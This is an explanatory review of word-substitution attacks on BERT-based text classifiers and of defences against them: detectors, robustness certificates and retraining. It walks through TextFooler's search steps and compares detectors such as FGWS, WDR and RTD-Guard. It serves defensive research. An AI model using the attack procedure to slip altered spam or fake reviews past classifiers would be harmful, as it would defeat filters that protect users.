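# Defending Pretrained Language Models Against Adversarial Text: Detectors, Robustness Verification and Functional Updates Compared

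## Word-substitution attacks and the three kinds of defence

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or positive and negative film reviews. Many classifiers build on a pretrained language model, a neural network that engineers first train on large amounts of general text and then adapt to one task. Such classifiers are accurate on ordinary text but brittle on text that someone has tampered with. Replacing a few words with near-synonyms can change the classifier's answer even though a person reads the same meaning. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Spammers and writers of fake reviews have reason to create them.

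There are three kinds of defence. A detector flags altered inputs. Robustness verification proves that no permitted change to the input can alter the model's answer. A functional update changes the numbers inside the model so that it makes fewer mistakes on altered text.

### From a sentence to a class

The best-known model of this type is BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT breaks a text into words and word pieces and represents each by an embedding, a list of numbers. Each layer of the network revises every embedding based on the words around it. BERT also puts a special marker at the start of the text, and the marker's embedding after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how engineers then add a "classification head", a final layer that turns the summary into a score for each class. They train the combined model on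 labelled examples, and it predicts the class with the highest score. BERT is old for this field but still in use. *NeoBERT* (2025) put the combined downloads of BERT and its successor RoBERTa at more than 110 million.

A pretrained language model represents "film" and "movie" as two different lists of numbers. Training usually makes the classifier treat the two words alike, but does not guarantee this in every sentence. An attacker looks for sentences where the classifier treats them differently.

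### How an attacker searches

A word-substitution attack tries to change a classifier's answer by replacing some of the words in a text with near-synonyms. For example, a person would call this ten-word film review positive: "Famous cast, lavish sets, familiar story, overall verdict: utterly riveting." A classifier might agree with a confidence of 0.95, and the attack would try to change its answer to negative.

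TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, shows the usual procedure. The attacker first deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the right class falls. If deleting "riveting" lowers it from 0.95 to 0.60, that word gets an importance of 0.35 and probably ranks first. For the top-ranked word, the attacker then gathers up to 50 near neighbours from a separate set of word embeddings, adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The attacker discards candidates with a different part of speech and those that make the new sentence too unlike the old one, according to a second network that scores sentence similarity. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, the attacker takes the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the replacement that lowers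 the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

On short film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On average, it changed 16.7% of the words in a review and sent the classifier 166 queries.

Attackers can also change individual characters or whole sentences. A character-level change misspells a word ("rivetting"), and a sentence-level change paraphrases the text or adds a sentence. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) point out in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that readers easily notice character changes and that spelling checkers can often reverse them. Paraphrases are harder to define as a finite list. Most work on defence has therefore concentrated on word substitution, where an exact list is possible.

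Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each embedding would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only send texts and read the replies. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, further divide black-box attackers into those who receive confidence scores and those who receive only the winning label. TextFooler needs the scores because it uses them to rank words. Access to gradients seems to make attacks more successful. In *WADBERT* (2026), which concerns a BERT-based filter for malicious web requests, a gradient-guided attack succeeded more often than any of four black-box attacks on both datasets. This is weak evidence, because the five attacks also use different substitution rules.

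### Ten words, nearly ten million versions

Any claim about robustness needs a statement of what the attacker may do. The list S(x, i) contains the words allowed at position i of the text x, including the original word. The perturbation set B(x) contains every text formed by choosing each position's word from its list. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives this definition, and most later work on verification uses a similar one.

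If each of the review's ten words can stay or change to one of four synonyms ("riveting" to "gripping", "absorbing", "engrossing" or "enthralling", for instance), the perturbation set has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 members. A computer that classifies a thousand texts a second could check them all in under three hours. A 200-word review with synonym lists of the same size has 5²⁰⁰ versions, about 10¹⁴⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

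In practice, the number of substitutes varies from word to word. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight neighbours per word and screened them for distance and fit with the context. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset still had a median of 10³¹ versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Limiting the number of changed words reduces these totals but does not make exhaustive checking practical. With at most three changes, the ten-word review has 8,441 versions; with at most 20, the 200-word review still has about 10³⁹.

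The attacker has a much easier job than the defender. The attacker needs only one version of the short review that the model gets wrong, and a search that visits each word once tries at most 40 substitutions. A defender who wants a guarantee has to account for all 9,765,625 versions.

### What each defence offers

A detector takes a text and returns 1 for "altered" or 0 for "clean". *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which the detector computes a suspicion score and returns 1 if the score exceeds a threshold. This output doesn't give the correct class of a flagged text, so somebody still has to decide whether to reject the text, send it to a person or try to repair it. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a corrector, which replaces the suspect words in a flagged text before the classifier runs again.

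Robustness verification works on one text at a time and computes a proof, called the text's certificate, that the classifier gives the same answer for every member of B(x). The certificate covers only that set, so one for the film review does not cover misspellings or a fifth synonym for "riveting". It also shows only that the answer is constant, not that it is correct. A classifier that labelled every review positive would earn a certificate for each of them. A failed proof does not mean that an attack exists. Jia and colleagues, for example, compute a range that contains every possible outcome but may also include impossible ones, so an error within the range may be one that no permitted text can produce.

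A functional update replaces the classifier with one that has new embeddings or new weights. The updated system still returns a class for every text, without a warning or a proof. Evidence that the update works comes from attacking the new model and counting the failures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) call such defences "empirical", as opposed to "certified", in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, which tested eleven defence methods under common rules. The kinds of defence can also be combined. For example, engineers can retrain a model so that proofs about it succeed more often.

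### What the scores count

Suppose a defended model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered reviews, a clean accuracy of 90%. An attack then alters those 900 reviews and makes the model misclassify 500 of them. The model still classifies 400 of the original 1,000 correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 40%. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which here is 500 out of 900, or 56%. The attack has to run against the defended model, because replaying texts that fooled an undefended model is a much easier test.

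If verification yields certificates for 250 of the correctly classified reviews, certified accuracy is 25%. For a given model and perturbation set, certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, which cannot exceed clean accuracy. Of the 400 reviews that withstood this attack, the 150 without certificates are unresolved, because verification did not prove that every perturbation in the set would fail.

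Detectors need a different measure, the false positive rate, which is the share of unaltered inputs that a detector wrongly flags. If it flags 50 of the 1,000 reviews, the rate is 5%. This rate should be reported with the share of altered texts that the detector catches, because a detector can catch them all by flagging everything. False positives also lower clean accuracy when the system rejects flagged texts. If the detector flags 5% of both the correctly and the incorrectly classified reviews, clean accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%.

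Detection rate, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy measure different things, so defences can't be ranked by comparing these figures directly. If a detector catches 95% of altered texts, that figure doesn't measure how many texts end up in the right class. A model's 40% accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its robustness, because a stronger attack may lower it. Another model's 25% certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds against every attack within the perturbation set, so that model might be the most robust of the three.

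Even scores on the same measure may not be comparable. Jin and colleagues reported 12.5% accuracy for BERT under TextFooler on AG News, a set of short news items in four topics. Li and colleagues reported 19.1% with the same kind of model, attack and dataset. Li's group capped the share of changed words at 30% and limited the number of queries, but each group also trained its own model, so the caps may not explain the whole gap. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of such limits in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They kept TextFooler's search, tightened its similarity limits until human judges generally agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

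Certified accuracy has a similar problem because it depends on how many changes the certificate must cover. *CluCERT* (2025) defines it at level δ as the share of inputs whose certificate holds for at least δ changed words. This share cannot increase as δ rises, so *AdaptDel* (2025) plots a curve and warns against reducing it to one number. Li and colleagues observe that all but one of the certified methods they reviewed assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, and their benchmark does not give the defender that information.

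### Where surveys draw the lines

The three families are one of several ways to divide the field. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) groups defences into adversarial training (training a model on perturbed inputs or embeddings), perturbation control, certification, and methods that fit none of these. An earlier survey, *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), has only two groups, one of which includes verification. The table roughly matches the published headings to the three families.

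| Source | Detectors | Verification | Functional updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | detection | certified robustness | model enhancement |
| Goyal and colleagues | perturbation control | certification | adversarial training |
| Wang and colleagues (2019) | detection | part of model enhancement | model enhancement |
| Wang and colleagues (2022) | adversarial restoration | certified robustness | adversarial training |
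| Zhu and colleagues | adversarial detection | no separate group | robust training |
| Li and colleagues | no group | certified defence | empirical defence |

The rows differ in where they place particular methods, as well as in the names they use. Synonym encoding gives every word in a synonym cluster the same code, so "riveting" and "gripping" enter the network as identical numbers. Shen and colleagues classify it as model enhancement. Goyal and colleagues list it under perturbation identification, although it does not check whether anyone has altered the text. It is a functional update by the definitions above, because it changes the model's embeddings.

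The 2019 survey classifies verification as a form of model enhancement. This makes some sense, because proofs often succeed only on models trained to be verifiable. But it also groups models that have only withstood some attacks with models that have robustness certificates.

### When the synonym is not a synonym

All of this assumes that the listed words are synonyms. If the list for "riveting" includes "baffling", the review can end "utterly baffling", which most readers would call negative. Morris and colleagues print a film review in which TextFooler made this replacement.

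Word-substitution attacks often use doubtful synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 swaps by an attack that draws on WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in one sense, but not in "I highly recommend it". In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate single swaps from four attacks. They then estimated how often all the swaps in a successful attack would preserve meaning, and concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not. The estimate treats the swaps in a text as independent, which they admit is not true.

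However, a substitution that changes a text's meaning may leave its class unchanged, and only the class matters for a classifier. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to label film and service reviews as positive or negative. The participants agreed with the official label for 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the adversarial ones, a drop of about 17 percentage points. The drop varied greatly by attack. Agreement was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly lower than for the originals, but 55.4% for two attacks that take replacements from a language model's predictions, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

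Where it does occur, it affects the three families differently. A classifier that switches to negative on "utterly baffling" is correct, but the usual scoring counts the switch as a successful attack and so understates accuracy under attack. A detector that flags the text is correct if an attacker swapped in the word, but the same flag is a false positive if a disappointed viewer wrote "baffling" originally.

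A functional update risks teaching the model to ignore differences that matter. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured this in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. After they trained BERT on texts with random swaps from synonym lists, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. They also tested replacing single words with antonyms, which should usually change the right answer. The rate at which the model kept its old answer rose from 56% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa. Their synonym lists came from ordinary word embeddings, in which opposites often lie close together, so the training swaps may have included some antonyms.

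Verification fares worst, in a sense, because a certificate can meet its definition and still guarantee a wrong answer. If the substitution list for the film review includes "baffling", a certificate is a valid proof that the classifier will call "utterly baffling" positive. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows the equivalent for real models, with small changes that altered the class according to human labellers but provably did not change the models' answers.

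## How detectors recognise altered text

Word-substitution attacks tend to leave two traces. The new words are often rarer than the old ones or fit the sentence less well, and a small further change will often bring back the classifier's original answer. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, give two reasons for this fragility. Training pushes ordinary texts well away from the boundary between classes, and an attacker stops as soon as the answer changes, which leaves the altered text only just across the boundary.

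Detectors use different suspicion scores to measure these traces, and the score determines what a detector needs. Some need only the classifier's outputs, while others need its gradients or examples of known attacks to train on.

### Rare words

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often each word occurs in a classifier's training data. They studied an attack called PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. In IMDB film reviews, the words that PWWS removed occurred about 990 times (geometric mean), and their replacements about 80 times.

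Their detector, FGWS, tries to undo such swaps. For each word whose frequency falls below a threshold δ, it gathers synonyms from WordNet and near neighbours from a set of word embeddings. It then substitutes the most frequent candidate, provided that this is more common than the word in the text. The classifier runs on the received text X and on the new version X′. If y is the class it predicts for X, and f(X)_y is its confidence in that class, FGWS flags the text when

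f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the unaltered texts in a validation set.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" by replacing "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, with a confidence of 0.563. When FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", the prediction returned to positive, with a confidence of 0.999. The classifier's confidence in "negative" fell by about 0.56, a clear sign of tampering.

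On IMDB, FGWS caught 76% of the PWWS texts at a false positive rate of 9.3%. On SST-2, a set of much shorter film reviews, it caught 66% at a false positive rate of 11.4%. FGWS needs word counts from the training data and two runs of the classifier. Mozes and colleagues used attack examples to tune δ, although Zhu and colleagues list FGWS among the methods that need none.

An obvious weakness of FGWS is that an attacker can choose common words. When Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words, the attacks had fewer candidates and lost much of their strength. But *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) reports that FGWS did poorly against attackers who knew about the detector.

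### Removing one word at a time

WDR, short for word-level differential reaction, tests fragility directly. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, replace each word in turn with a marker for "unknown word" and record the classifier's logits, its raw class scores before it converts them to probabilities. If y* is the class predicted for the full text, the score of word xᵢ is

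WDR(xᵢ) = (logit of y* without xᵢ) − (highest logit of any other class without xᵢ).

A negative score means that the answer changes when that one word goes.

One example is a hostile film review containing "worst trash" and "sick joke". The score is the logit for the class predicted from the full review minus the logit for the other class, both measured after a word is removed. With "worst" removed, the logit for negative is 1.68 and the logit for positive is −1.75, so the score is 3.43 and the review is still classified as negative. An attacker then changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier calls the review positive. With "tough" removed, the logit for positive is −1.50 and the logit for negative is 2.14, so the score is −3.64. Removing "silly" instead gives −2.75, so either removal restores the correct label.

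WDR sorts the scores of all the words and passes the list to a small model made of 29 decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 clean and 1,500 altered reviews. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are altered) and recall (the share of altered texts that are flagged). After training on PWWS attacks, WDR scored 92.1 out of 100 on PWWS, 94.2 on TextFooler and 88.0 on BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT's predictions. FGWS scored only 65.6 on BAE. WDR's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because it runs the classifier once for every word.

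Removing a word leaves a gap, which makes the text unusual. MLMD, the detector that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, fills the gap. It masks each word, and a masked language model, which is trained to predict missing words, proposes three replacements. MLMD flags the text if the share of refilled versions that keep the original class is below a threshold. With a BERT classifier on AG News, MLMD's accuracy against TextFooler was 98.3%, compared with 97.0% for WDR and 87.8% for FGWS. On IMDB it was level with WDR. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so MLMD runs the classifier on 645 refilled versions. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a mixture of clean and altered texts, so the method needs some attack examples.

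*TextDefense* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same word-by-word deletions but measures how widely importance is spread across the words. If deleting word i lowers the model's confidence by sᵢ, the word's importance is |sᵢ| and the text's score is −Σ|sᵢ| log|sᵢ|. With natural logarithms, one word with an importance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.35, while ten words with 0.05 each give 1.50. In clean texts, importance tends to be low everywhere or concentrated in a few relevant words, whereas in altered texts many irrelevant words matter as well.

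### Measurements inside the network

A defender who runs the classifier can also examine its internal features, the numbers it computes from a text. KiYoon Yoo and colleagues introduced one such method, robust density estimation (RDE), in 2022. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, RDE assumes that the features of ordinary texts follow a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. The density falls as a text's features move away from the centre, with distance measured relative to the usual spread in each direction, and RDE flags texts with low density. It needs clean training texts and the internal features, but no attack examples.

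GradMask, also from 2022, uses gradients to find the words that most influence the predicted class, then masks them and measures the change in confidence. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, it worked best when it masked only one or two tokens (words or word pieces). The most influential words in a clean text carry its meaning, such as "riveting" in a film review. Masking several of them also shifts the confidence, which causes more false alarms.

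UAPAD disturbs the whole text instead of selected words. It adds one fixed list of numbers, δ, to the embeddings. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, compute δ without the classifier's training data. They take the embeddings of unrelated sentences and adjust them until the classifier is more than 85% confident about each. They then change δ step by step to increase the classifier's error on all of them, while keeping the size of δ fixed. The finished δ pushes most inputs towards a single class. At half strength, it usually changes the answer for an altered text but not for a clean one, so the rule is simply to flag x if

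f(x) ≠ f(x + 0.5δ).

The two runs can take place in parallel. Against successful TextFooler attacks, UAPAD's accuracy was 95.8% on AG News and 84.1% on IMDB. When Gao and colleagues added failed attempts, which a filter in use would also receive, accuracy fell to 88.6% and 78.3%.

For each text, Zheng and colleagues search for the change to its embeddings, within a small distance ε, that produces the largest loss (the classifier's error measured against its own predicted class). They call this largest loss the text's sharpness and use it as the score. To find it, the detector changes the embeddings in small steps along the gradient that increases the loss, and brings them back within ε if they move too far. Some texts get closer to their maximum than others in the same number of steps, which makes the scores hard to compare, so the detector adjusts the step size until every text reaches a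 similar level of convergence. Without this adjustment, accuracy against BERT-Attack on AG News dropped from 96.3% to 87.6%. (BERT-Attack, like BAE, draws its replacements from BERT's predictions.) Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation, because each text needs several gradient calculations.

GPS, by Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, ignores the classifier's answer and measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves. It first averages the last-layer embeddings into one list of numbers, e. It then ranks the words by gradient and masks the top 20 one at a time. For each masked word k it computes

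sₖ = 1 − cos(e, eₖ),

where eₖ is the embedding with that word masked. A value of 0 means that the embedding's direction did not change. In "The film was severely awful", masking "awful" gives 0.014. If an attacker has changed the word to "terrible", masking it gives 0.028. The average over all masked words was also about twice as high in altered texts as in clean ones.

Tuck and Verma trained a small recurrent network on labelled clean and altered texts. It processes each word's sensitivity and importance in order, then decides whether to flag the text. Masking 20 random words instead of choosing them by gradient ranking produced almost the same twofold difference in average sensitivity, but detection was much worse. On AG News with a RoBERTa classifier, accuracy against TextFooler was 77.5%, compared with 88.7% for gradient ranking. Average sensitivity alone therefore seems to miss much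 of the useful information.

### Out-of-place words: RTD-Guard worked through

RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, combines both traces. It finds words that look out of place, then checks whether the classifier's answer depends on them. For the first step, it uses the discriminator from ELECTRA, a pretrained language model. During ELECTRA's pretraining, another network replaces about 15% of the tokens in a sentence with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator learns to estimate the probability that each token is a replacement. This is close to the task of finding an attacker's substitutions, so RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training.

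One of their examples is a news item about a couple who adopt a three-year-old Russian orphan called Victoria. The classifier assigns it to World with a confidence of 0.99. An attacker changes "adopts" to "enact" and "Victoria" to "Clockwork", and the answer becomes Sci/Tech at 0.72. RTD-Guard handles the altered item as follows:

1. The discriminator computes a replacement probability for every token.
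2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities. Here they are the second half of "enact", both pieces of "Clockwork" and two symbols from a garbled apostrophe.
3. The classifier runs on the received text and on the masked text. The first run gives Sci/Tech at 0.72. The second gives World at 0.99, which leaves at most 0.01 for Sci/Tech.
4. The score is the squared change in confidence for the class predicted in the first run, at least (0.72 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.50.
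5. The threshold is 0.09, equivalent to a change of 0.3 in confidence, so RTD-Guard flags the item.

If masking had changed the confidence only from 0.97 to 0.90, the score would have been about 0.005 and the item would have passed.

RTD-Guard does not have to find every altered word. In a report on an Olympic cycling race, the attacker changed 11 words and the classifier labelled the text Sci/Tech. Masking five tokens restored the Sports label at 0.98. Choosing the right tokens seems to matter most, and the method of removing them matters little. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the suspicious tokens or replaced them with new words instead of masking them, detection on AG News changed by less than four percentage points.

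The requirements of the main detectors differ widely:

| Detector | Use of attack examples | Access to the classifier | Work per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | tuning the frequency threshold | confidence scores, training word counts | 2 runs |
| WDR | training | logits | about 1 run per word |
| MLMD | setting the threshold | predicted class | about 3 runs per word |
| RDE | none | internal features, clean training texts | 1 run |
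| GradMask | none for training | gradients | 2 runs and a gradient |
| UAPAD | none | embeddings | 2 runs |
| Sharpness | setting the threshold | gradients | several gradient steps |
| GPS | training | gradients and internal embeddings | about 21 runs and a gradient |
| RTD-Guard | none for training | confidence scores | 2 runs and 1 of ELECTRA |

### Detection scores and running times

Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with six other detectors on AG News, IMDB and a set of Yelp restaurant reviews. They attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, the stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues.

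AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three altered texts score 0.50, 0.30 and 0.04, and three clean texts score 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01. The altered text has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 89%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a working detector needs one.

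To measure detection at a 10% false positive rate, the tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 10% of clean texts, then calculates the share of altered texts it catches. A detector that scores 98% on this measure still flags 100 of every 1,000 clean texts, which is a serious drawback where attacks are rare.

RTD-Guard matched or beat every other detector on both measures in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was TF-adj on IMDB, where RDE had an AUC of 98.0% and RTD-Guard 96.5%. The table gives the results for BAE on IMDB and the time each detector took to process 2,444 AG News texts on one graphics card.

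| Detector | AUC, BAE on IMDB | Caught at 10% false positives | Time for 2,444 news texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 98.1% | 98.0% | 35.3 s |
| WDR | 95.7% | 95.9% | 384.1 s |
| RDE | 95.6% | 93.1% | 63.9 s |
| GradMask | 95.2% | 92.3% | 168.3 s |
| FGWS | 70.9% | 62.1% | 78.3 s |
| Classifier alone | – | – | 8.9 s |

FGWS does badly here because BAE chooses words that BERT predicts in that position, and these are often common. The other detectors are much closer together, and on Yelp RTD-Guard's lead over WDR was sometimes less than a percentage point. Its speed advantage is larger. RTD-Guard's two classifier runs take 17.8 seconds and the ELECTRA discriminator takes another 17.5, about four times as long in total as classification alone. WDR takes 43 times as long as classification alone, roughly as expected given that it runs the classifier once per word and the news items have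 a median length of 44 words. The gap should be wider on IMDB, where the median is 161.

The comparison did not include UAPAD, GPS, MLMD or the sharpness-based detector, and scores from separate papers are a poor substitute for a direct test. For RDE against TF-adj on AG News, Zhu and colleagues report an AUC of 95.4%, but Zheng and colleagues report 67.0%. Both groups attacked BERT classifiers, so the difference probably comes from how they generated and selected the altered texts. Running times also differ between papers. For 1,500 texts from SST-2, Gao and colleagues measured 3.4 seconds for the classifier alone, 3.6 for UAPAD, 4.2 for FGWS and 76.8 for RDE, whereas Zhu and colleagues found RDE faster than FGWS. One possible reason is that Gao's group counted the time needed to fit the Gaussian.

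A stricter threshold can also reveal weaknesses that a single average hides. Zheng and colleagues set each detector to catch 95% of altered texts and counted the clean texts that still passed. Against TextFooler on AG News, 96.1% of clean texts passed the sharpness-based detector, 77.3% passed RDE, and none passed FGWS. This is probably because FGWS gives a score of zero to any text in which it finds nothing to replace. If more than 5% of the altered texts have that score, FGWS can catch 95% only by flagging every text.

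### Substitutions and misspellings

GPS's accuracy depends on the type of attack. Tuck and Verma tested it on TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. Its accuracy, averaged over three datasets and two classifiers, was 93% on DeepWordBug, 89% on TextFooler and 83% on BERT-Attack. They summarise GPS's accuracy as over 85%, but it was lower in five of the six BERT-Attack settings and fell to 75.5% in one. The sharpness-based detector varied less, averaging 85%, 87% and 85% on the same three attacks. It did slightly better than GPS on BERT-Attack and much worse on misspellings.

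Tuck and Verma (2025), in the extended version of *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, looked for the cause by checking how well each ranking method placed the altered words near the top. Better rankings went with better detection for BERT-Attack and TextFooler, with rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.52 (1 would be perfect agreement). For DeepWordBug the correlation was −0.10, not distinguishable from zero. Similarly, with a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB, choosing which words to mask at random instead of by gradient lowered GPS's accuracy by 10 percentage points against BERT-Attack but only two against DeepWordBug. Misspellings may disturb the embedding of the whole text so much that masking almost any word exposes them.

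GPS trained on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, had an F1 of 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack, which substitutes words. When trained on BERT-Attack, it scored 0.862 on DeepWordBug. A defender who collects only misspellings, which are the easiest attacks to notice, may therefore have a detector that misses many word substitutions.

### Innocent texts in dialect or full of rare names

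Detectors could mistake unusual but unaltered text for an attack. Examples include a Glaswegian's "Film wis pure mingin", where "mingin" means disgusting, and a news item full of unfamiliar surnames. None of the research groups tested dialect, but the detectors' scoring rules suggest where each would go wrong.

RDE is probably the detector most likely to wrongly flag unaltered text in a rare dialect, because it measures how unfamiliar a text is. If the training data contained little Scots, the features of a Scots review may lie far from the centre of the Gaussian. RDE would then flag the review even if the classifier's answer were correct and stable. The same applies to detectors that score how improbable a text is under a general language model.

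FGWS also starts from rare words, but it raises an alarm only if replacing them lowers the classifier's confidence. If it has no synonym for "mingin", the review passes. A dialect word that has another meaning in standard English is riskier. "Greeting" means crying in Scots, and replacing it with "welcoming" could change how a classifier scores a review. Replacing a rare surname with a common one is usually harmless in a film review, but in a news item the common surname might belong to a famous footballer and shift the classifier's prediction towards Sports.

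RTD-Guard should handle names better. Zhu and colleagues found that in clean sentences the discriminator's top-ranked tokens are typically proper nouns, rare entities and connecting words, which the classifier seldom relies on. Dialect is harder because the unfamiliar word may carry the opinion, as with "mingin", and masking it removes the whole judgement. Short texts make this worse because RTD-Guard always masks five tokens, which is about a tenth of a typical AG News item but half of a ten-word review. The datasets in Zhu's comparison all have median lengths of 44 words or more.

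WDR, GradMask, GPS, UAPAD and the sharpness-based detector all measure how fragile a prediction is, so they would wrongly flag unaltered text that the classifier only just gets right. If "mingin" is the only word in the review that the classifier has learned to treat as negative, removing it may change the answer, as it can in an altered text. Results on short reviews suggest that this happens in standard English too. Mosca and colleagues applied the WDR detector they had trained on IMDB to short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. It caught 85% of the texts altered by PWWS, but its F1 was 74. On a balanced test set, those figures imply that it flagged more than a third of the unaltered reviews.

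The closest evidence on informal language comes from TextDefense, whose AUC was between 96% and 98% on Amazon product reviews but between 84% and 93% on Twitter messages. However, the Twitter task was to detect abuse, and Shen and colleagues suspect the AUC was lower because the attacks had replaced abusive words with harmless ones. When they tested classifiers on reviews from a site not used in training, the AUC stayed between 89% and 98%. But AUC compares clean and altered texts from the same new site, so it can stay high even if all the scores rise and the old threshold flags far too many clean texts.

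Tuck and Verma carried a fixed threshold from one dataset to another. The sharpness-based detector's F1 fell from 0.913 on Yelp to 0.755 on IMDB, while that of GPS, trained on Yelp, fell only from 0.883 to 0.878. A threshold that suits the test data as a whole can still work badly for a minority of writers. If 5% of reviewers write in Scots and a detector flags every one of their reviews, its overall false positive rate can still be about 10% if it flags about 5% of everyone else's.

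## What a detector's accuracy does and does not guarantee

If a detector catches 98% of the altered texts in a test, that figure applies only to the attacks in the test, but defenders usually also want to know how it would do against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every attack up to a certain size can be used to build a classifier that withstands every attack up to half that size and never rejects a text. Robust classifiers are very hard to build, so a claim to have a robust detector deserves about as much suspicion as a claim to have a robust classifier.

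### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The theorem treats the classifier and the detector as one system f, which either assigns a text a class or rejects it. Let x be an unaltered text, y its correct class, and d(x, x̂) the distance between x and an altered version x̂. The system is robust on x at distance ε if

- f(x) = y, and
- for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, f(x̂) is either y or "reject".

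The robust risk with detection is the share of texts on which the system is not robust. A system that rejected everything would fail the first condition on every text. A single altered version that gets a wrong class without an alarm is enough to fail the second condition, even if no known attack would find it. For a classifier that cannot reject, the robust risk is the share of texts with at least one misclassified version within the distance.

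The theorem has two premises. One is that d is a metric. This means, among other things, that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route: d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). Mathematicians call this last property the triangle inequality. The other premise is that the system has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr then constructs a classifier whose robust risk is at most β at distance ε/2. It handles a received text x̂ as follows:

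1. Run the system on x̂. If it assigns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the texts within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the class of that text.
3. If there is no such text, return a random class.

To see why this works, take a text x on which the system is robust and any altered version x̂ within ε/2 of it. If the system assigns x̂ a class, that class must be y, because x̂ is also within ε. If the system rejects x̂, the search in step 2 cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other accepted text x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

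d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is within ε of the original. Since the system did not reject x′, its class must be y, so the new classifier is right in every case. It is also at least as accurate as the system on unaltered texts, because it copies every class that the system assigns.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "yes" and 111 for "no". If noise flips at most two digits, the receiver can always detect the error, because turning one codeword into the other takes three flips. If it flips at most one, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearer codeword. In Tramèr's construction, the original text corresponds to the codeword and the altered text to the noisy message.

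### Ten swaps with rejection, five without

For word substitution, an obvious measure of distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. If the attacker may put any word in any position, this is a metric, and a detector robust to ten swaps can be turned into a classifier robust to five. Suppose an attacker changes five words of a 200-word review and the detector rejects the result. The classifier tries texts that differ from the received one in at most five positions. Each of these differs from the original in at most ten, so if the detector accepts one, the class predicted for that text is correct.

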